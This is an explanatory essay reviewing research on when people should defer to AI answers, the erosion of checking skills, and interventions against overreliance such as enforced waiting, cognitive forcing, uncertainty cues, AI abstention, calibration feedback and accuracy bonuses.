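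Establishing that a source is reliable takes a fair number of checks. If an AI were wrong 5% of the time, a user who checked 60 randomly chosen answers would still have about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). A large drop in reliability takes fewer checks to notice. Suppose a user checks 20 answers and becomes suspicious if at least three are wrong. If the error rate has risen from 5% to 20%, she will notice about 79% of the time. If it is still 5%, she will become suspicious about 8% of the time.

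People who always defer may also lose the ability to check. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require working with graphs on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. In a separate set of placement tests, response times did not fall in this way when a supervisor was present.

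Students also seemed to remember less. On randomly assigned questions in supervised tests, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, enough to lower a 70% chance of a right answer to about 64%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, as expected if students were using AI. But the study had no direct data on who used it, and the estimate for supervised tests is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval is a fall of 2% to 44%).

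Rismanchian and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bastani and others with about 1,000 students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised the students' practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without it by 17%. Calculators seem to have had a different effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which using calculators improved students' skills, and concludes that the effect of generative AI is still an open question.

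If deferring to AI does weaken people's skills, the harm won't show in their current accuracy. In the model, *f* would gradually fall, and the user would be less able to catch mistakes if the AI became less reliable. Accepting an answer can therefore be a bad way to learn a subject even when it is a sensible way to get the answer.

### Offloading or surrender?

Shaw and Nave distinguish offloading a task to an AI from surrendering to it by whether the person stays in charge of the reasoning, but they measured this by the person's final answer. When the chatbot was wrong, they counted the case as surrender if the person followed the advice, and as offloading if the person overrode it and found the right answer. Of these cases, 73.2% counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the advice but still got the problem wrong.

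This measure counts some sensible people as having surrendered. Suppose a woman has tested an AI, found it right 95% of the time and decided to rely on it for questions where mistakes do little harm. She will follow most of its wrong answers, and each will count as surrender. The measure also misses anyone who copies a right answer without reading the question. The same problem arises with calculators, the standard example of offloading, because hardly anyone checks their sums. People stay in charge of a calculator mainly by deciding when to use it.

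Shaw and Nave write that surrender "is not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice, but they also describe surrender as giving up critical evaluation. Both can be true if surrender is sometimes a lucky or harmless habit. But a person who has good reasons for deferring has evaluated the source, even if she hasn't evaluated the answer, and calling both cases surrender hides this difference. The same problem arises when Rismanchian and colleagues treat the decline in study time in the ALEKS data as a sign of surrender across the student population, since some students may have deliberately put finishing the homework ahead of learning from it.

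It is less clear whether people in Shaw and Nave's experiments were reasonable to defer to the chatbot. They didn't know how often it was wrong, and in the first experiment, someone who copied all its answers would have solved about 50% of the problems, slightly more than people solved without it. But many of the problems were easy to check, and the chatbot raised people's confidence about twice as much as their accuracy.

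### The pilot who may lack oxygen

So far, we have treated the user's own reliability as a fixed number. In real life she has to estimate it, and sometimes she learns that it has fallen. The philosopher Adam Elga devised an example of this, in which a pilot is at risk of hypoxia. In the version that Schoenfield (2015) discusses in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, the pilot has just worked out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii when ground control warns her that, at her altitude, such calculations are right only half the time.

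Real pilots can face something similar. In *Lingering altitude effects during piloting and navigation in a synthetic cockpit*, Beer, Morse and colleagues (2023) warn that moderate hypoxia may be dangerous because it may impair a pilot too slightly for the pilot to notice.

Elga and Christensen argue that such evidence should lower a person's confidence even if her reasoning was perfect. Christensen imagines being in an experiment with a drug that makes 80% of people hopeless at logic puzzles while leaving them feeling normal. He solves a practice puzzle, feels certain of the answer, and then learns that the drug was in his coffee. He might be one of the 20% who are immune, but he can't use the correctness of his answer to argue that he is, because people affected by the drug would make the same argument with equal conviction.

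Christensen concludes that he has to set aside, or "bracket", at least some of his reasons for the answer. If the puzzle had been about a drug dose for a critically ill patient, he argues, it would be wrong to write the prescription without asking someone else to confirm the reasoning. Elga's method is to estimate how likely one was to be right in such a situation, without relying on one's own reasoning about the disputed question. This gives the pilot a 50% chance of having been right.

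The drawback is that if the pilot calculated correctly, she gives up a conclusion that her evidence fully supports, since her instrument readings guarantee that she has enough fuel. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that any theory that requires this needs two levels of justification, one for how to respond to the instruments and one for how to respond to signs that one has responded badly. The levels can then conflict, because the pilot should believe that she has enough fuel according to the first but not according to the second. As Skipper explains in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, Lasonen-Aarnio sees no satisfactory way to rule out cases in which a person can't avoid being irrational, and therefore doubts that such signs can always undermine a rational belief. Skipper thinks that a theory can avoid these dilemmas. Conee,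 in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, also defends the view that doubts about one's own reasoning can undermine a belief, and argues that some versions of it escape Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument.

Schoenfield raises a different problem for the idea that people should match their confidence to their expected reliability. It isn't clear which conclusion that confidence should apply to. If it applies to whatever they concluded, a good record can justify bad reasoning. Someone who is usually good at reasoning about coins might see 100 heads in a row and decide that the next toss will be tails. Her record would justify her confidence in that prediction, even though she reached it through the gambler's fallacy.

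The alternative is that people should have that confidence in whatever their evidence actually supports. Suppose the pilot's evidence shows that she doesn't have enough fuel, but she concludes that she does and then learns that she is 60% reliable. On this view, she should be 60% confident that she doesn't have enough. Schoenfield finds this strange and sees no good motivation for it. She sketches a solution that doesn't treat the principle as a rule about which beliefs are rational.

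Lasonen-Aarnio and Schoenfield raise serious problems for a general theory, but they don't give the pilot a good reason to fly on. She can't tell by examining her own reasoning whether her calculation is sound. If pilots' conclusions were as unreliable as ground control says and they had nowhere else to land, about half of those who ignored such warnings would die.

### What a tired or hurried person should conclude

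A person who is tired or rushed has reason to trust her own judgment less, but no reason to think an AI has become more reliable. Suppose she would be right 70% of the time when rested and 50% when tired, and the AI is right 60% of the time. She should prefer her own answer when rested and the AI's when tired. But when she takes the AI's answer, she should be only about 60% confident in it.

Her objections to the AI's answers may also be less reliable than usual. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with a 30-second limit, people who consulted the chatbot failed to follow 32.6% of its right answers and 27.7% of its wrong ones. On those figures, people were no more likely to reject an answer when it was wrong, and overriding the AI would lower accuracy unless it was wrong more than half the time. However, timeouts may explain part of this result.

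A hurried person therefore has little reason to override an AI on a vague feeling that something is off, at least if the AI has a good record on similar questions. She has better reason if she can point to a specific mistake, such as a sum that doesn't add up, because she or someone else can confirm it without relying on her general state of mind. If the stakes are high and she can neither find such a mistake nor rule one out, accepting the AI's answer and insisting on her own are both poor choices. Christensen's sleepless resident can instead ask a rested colleague or recheck the diagnosis later, and the pilot can land somewhere nearer than Hawaii.

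## Which measures bring the checks back?

A messaging app could make the man wait a minute before he forwards his cousin's message, ask him whether he thinks it is accurate, or show him how often he has passed on false rumours. These measures target hesitation, doubt and second-order reasoning. Researchers have tested similar measures, as well as payments that give people a reason to check. Several of them lead people to reject more wrong answers, but some also lead people to reject right ones, and some take more time and effort than people may be willing to give.

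### Making people wait

In *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024) gave 598 people the three problems from Frederick's test and three newer ones. Some had to wait 60 seconds before entering each answer, others had 30 seconds to answer, and the rest had no restrictions. The results imply that people solved about 49% of the problems after a wait, 36% with the deadline and 43% with neither.

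The benefit of waiting is less certain than it looks from these figures. It was statistically significant when the researchers counted every answer separately, but each person gave six answers, and a comparison of people's total scores fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). A minute is also a long wait for about six more right answers in 100. If people would otherwise have answered in 20 seconds, each extra right answer takes about 11 minutes of added waiting.

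Asking people to slow down is easier than forcing them to, but it may achieve less. *Activating reflective thinking* (2020) cites an experiment by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which prompts to think slowly improved performance only to a limited extent.

In medicine, such instructions have mostly failed. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, had 204 residents (doctors in specialist training) diagnose 20 written cases. They told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took longer (89 seconds per case, compared with 69) but was about as accurate (45.0% of cases correct, compared with 44.5%). The groups came from different years and were not randomly assigned, so a difference in ability could have hidden a small benefit.

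In *Diagnostic Errors*, surgical trainees made about as many mistakes when they had 30 minutes for a set of cases as when they had 15. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which slowing down did not help trainees and senior doctors with cases designed to mislead them.

A likely reason for the difference is that waiting gives people time but no new knowledge. Many people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem could do the arithmetic if they doubted their answer. A doctor who has never learned to recognize a disease won't identify it by thinking for another 20 seconds. A pause might help her more if she used it to look something up or ask a colleague.

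### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing*, arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

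In the ordinary versions of the task, the AI's suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the forcing versions, people had to do something before seeing the suggestion. Depending on the version, they gave their own answer, which they could then revise, waited 30 seconds, or clicked a button. The analysis covered 199 people, most of whom tried two versions.

| Share of ingredients people identified correctly | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
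|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI suggested a wrong ingredient for a meal, people chose it 64% of the time if they saw its answer at once, and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. People with cognitive forcing still did much worse on these meals than people without AI, and forcing did not reliably improve accuracy overall.

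The averages imply that when the AI was right, people identified the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its answer at once and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore added about 19 right answers per 100 when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 per 100 when it was right. At these rates, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 / (5 + 19) ≈ 0.21). If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The loss of 5 is a rough estimate and may be partly due to chance, but it shows how a measure can reduce overreliance without making people more accurate.

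People found the forcing versions more complex than the ordinary ones but did not like them reliably less. The half of participants who most enjoyed effortful thinking followed 57% of the wrong ingredient suggestions with the forcing versions, compared with 77% with the ordinary ones. For the other half, the drop from 50% to 37% was not reliable. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing mainly helps people who already do well, but they analysed the two halves separately, which doesn't show that the effects differed. The people who enjoyed effortful thinking also trusted and liked the forcing versions less.

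The three forcing versions did not reliably differ from one another, so this experiment gives designers no strong reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button.

### Prompting people to doubt

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tried to get people to question their judgments by having them *consider the opposite*. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment research on whether it deters murder. People tend to judge such research more harshly when it contradicts their own view. This bias shrank when participants were told to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite, but not when they were told to be fair and unbiased. The first instruction gave them a specific question to answer, whereas people who think they are already being fair may not know what to change.

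Considering alternatives is harder when people have to come up with them on their own. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), 186 students diagnosed fictional cases. Some relied on first impressions, while others had to think of other diagnoses and look for evidence for and against them. Neither a short nor a long version of this exercise, called guided reflection, made the students more accurate. Earlier studies had found benefits, so guided reflection may help only people who know enough to judge the alternatives.

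An AI could suggest the alternatives, but people may not want them. Sabouri and colleagues tested eight styles of advice, and participants least liked the one that offered competing interpretations, largely because it took time. Accuracy improved most with direct answers and step-by-step explanations. However, the researchers wrote the direct answers using reliable evidence, so this result doesn't show that direct answers are best when an AI may be wrong.

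*Accuracy prompts* take much less time. They remind people to think about whether a claim is true, for example by asking them to rate the accuracy of one headline before they decide which others to share. In 2022, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. The prompts made people more selective about what they would share, mainly by making them about 10% less willing to share false headlines than a control group. In an independent replication in 2021, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues found no reliable effect at first and a small one after they recruited more people. These experiments measured what people were willing to share, so they don't show whether a prompt would make someone check a chatbot's answer.

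### AI that shows its uncertainty

An AI can also signal which of its answers deserve doubt. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI expressed uncertainty with words such as "I'm not sure, but...". The size of the effect depended on the phrasing. In other work by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources encouraged people to rely on right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

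A confidence percentage may be easier to ignore. In one ordinary version of the meal task, the AI stated its confidence whenever it was uncertain, but this made no reliable difference compared with giving only an explanation.

People can also misread such signals. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the car's photographs with one of its specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. Seeing the assessments agree made people follow the advice more, whether or not it was right, but seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so in this study agreement was no reason to trust the advice more, and people were right to ignore disagreement.

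### AI that declines to answer

An AI that declines to answer when it would probably be wrong gives people fewer wrong answers to accept. It might also change how they treat the answers it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this second effect in an experiment with 455 people.

Everyone made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. They chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds. One group received advice every time. The other saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. People in this group believed that the AI advised only when it judged its input to be beneficial, but the researchers had chosen the two decisions at random. The researchers measured acceptance on the last two decisions, when both groups received the same kind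 of advice.

| How people rated their own financial expertise | Accepted advice from an AI that always advised | Accepted advice from an AI that sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed reliably between the two groups, but the drop among people with lower self-ratings was not reliable in the main analysis. How expert people thought they were predicted their response to abstention, but their actual accuracy before seeing the advice did not.

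Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts tire from repeatedly weighing advice against their own opinion. These participants reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to advise (2.14 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the researchers estimate that this explained only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance. When self-rated experts had first chosen a poor option, their acceptance of advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session if the AI always advised, and rose slightly if it sometimes declined. This suggests that abstention kept them from losing interest in the advice, though the fall was only marginally significant.

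The experiment doesn't show that people become more careful when an AI abstains. All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it could never lead anyone to a worse option. If an AI gave some bad advice, the same increase in acceptance could make self-rated experts follow more of the bad advice. The participants also had to choose an option every time, so it is unknown whether an AI that admits it can't answer would make people more willing to say "I don't know" themselves.

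### Feedback and calibration training

People can learn how much to trust their own judgment if they find out how often they are right. In 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported training people in *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right about 80% of the time when she is 80% sure. Participants made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each one. They improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came right after the first feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

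Better calibration doesn't necessarily help people find their mistakes. Ben, the reader whose confidence was a poor guide to which headlines he had misjudged, could become better calibrated just by feeling less sure of every answer. To find more of his mistakes, he would have to learn how they differ from his right answers.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, feedback weakened people's tendency to adopt an AI's confidence. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, feedback combined with payment led people to reject more wrong AI advice without rejecting more right advice. Feedback is harder to give outside the laboratory, because someone has to know the right answer. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out.

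Another option is to show people how they are using an AI. Welzel and Vincent built a writing tool that displays how closely a person's text resembles the AI's suggestions. The tool seemed to make writers more aware of what they had reused, but only four people tested it. It also doesn't show whether the reused ideas are correct.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Even someone who knows exactly how reliable she and the AI are may follow the AI when she would do better alone, because thinking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this with a simple model. Suppose a right answer earns *r*, a wrong one costs *k*, and solving a problem oneself takes effort worth *c*. If the AI is right with probability *q* and the person would be right with probability *h*, she does at least as well by accepting its answer when

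*q* ≥ *h* − *c* / (*r* + *k*).

If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and avoiding the effort is worth 1 penny to her, the last term is about 0.17. She will then accept an answer from an AI that is right 65% of the time, even if she would be right 80% of the time on her own. That is sensible for her but bad for an employer who wants accurate answers. A bonus of *c* / *h*, here 1.25 pence, for each problem she solves correctly on her own would make up for the effort.

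Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses by giving 180 people five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs. People saw the AI's label and confidence, then accepted the label or chose to label the photograph themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus 3 pence if they had chosen to label the photograph themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for labelling a photograph correctly themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's label.

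| Images on which | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was less sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and the AI do about equally well | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| The AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| People do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's label much less often, but the largest drop came on images where the AI did better. This did less damage than one might expect, because many people chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's label anyway. They did so most often when every image carried a bonus, and some admitted doing it for the money. Participants saw the AI's label before choosing, so the researchers couldn't tell who had worked out the answer themselves.

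Overall accuracy was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with a bonus on every image and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report that these differences were statistically significant after weighting the data. But each is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people per group, an ordinary test could not distinguish a difference that small from chance. The targeted bonus looked most useful on images where people did better than the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. It also made the task more mentally demanding.

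Payment can encourage people to check their answers without rewarding disagreement with an AI. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, people who could lose money on wrong answers were more willing to say "I don't know". Having to justify an answer can also motivate people to check it, especially if they know beforehand that someone will ask how they reached it.

### When people are busy or short of time

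Researchers have tested most of these measures on people who had enough time, although people in a hurry may need them more. Someone with ten seconds to decide can't use a 30-second pause and could consider the opposite only briefly. A warning that an AI is unsure may not help much if that person has no time to find a better answer.

Some direct evidence supports having people answer before they see the AI's advice when they are under time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' task with sick aliens, a timer reliably increased overreliance when the advice appeared with the problem, but not when people answered first. However, they also had extra time to respond to the advice when they answered first, which may partly explain the difference.

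Bonuses changed people's behaviour in Holstein and colleagues' experiment, even though everyone had only about ten seconds per image. But nobody worked without the time limit, so the experiment can't show whether hurrying weakened the bonuses' effect.

Less is known about mental load. *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) examined whether interruptions combined with time pressure cause diagnostic errors. The review of emergency medicine reports that emergency physicians and residents were no more accurate when they worked under slower conditions or without interruptions. An AI that declines to answer might suit busy people because it gives them less advice to weigh, but Wolczynski and colleagues did not vary how busy people were.

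One way to save time is to interrupt people only when an AI is likely to be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues propose using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it should help most. People would lose less time on good advice and might tolerate the interruptions better. The targeted bonus worked in a similar way, and so did the traffic-light ratings that improved physicians' reasoning when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. But these methods depend on predicting the AI's mistakes. If a system pauses only when the AI's confidence is low, people will see the mistakes it makes with high confidence without any pause, and may take the lack of one as a sign that the answer is safe.
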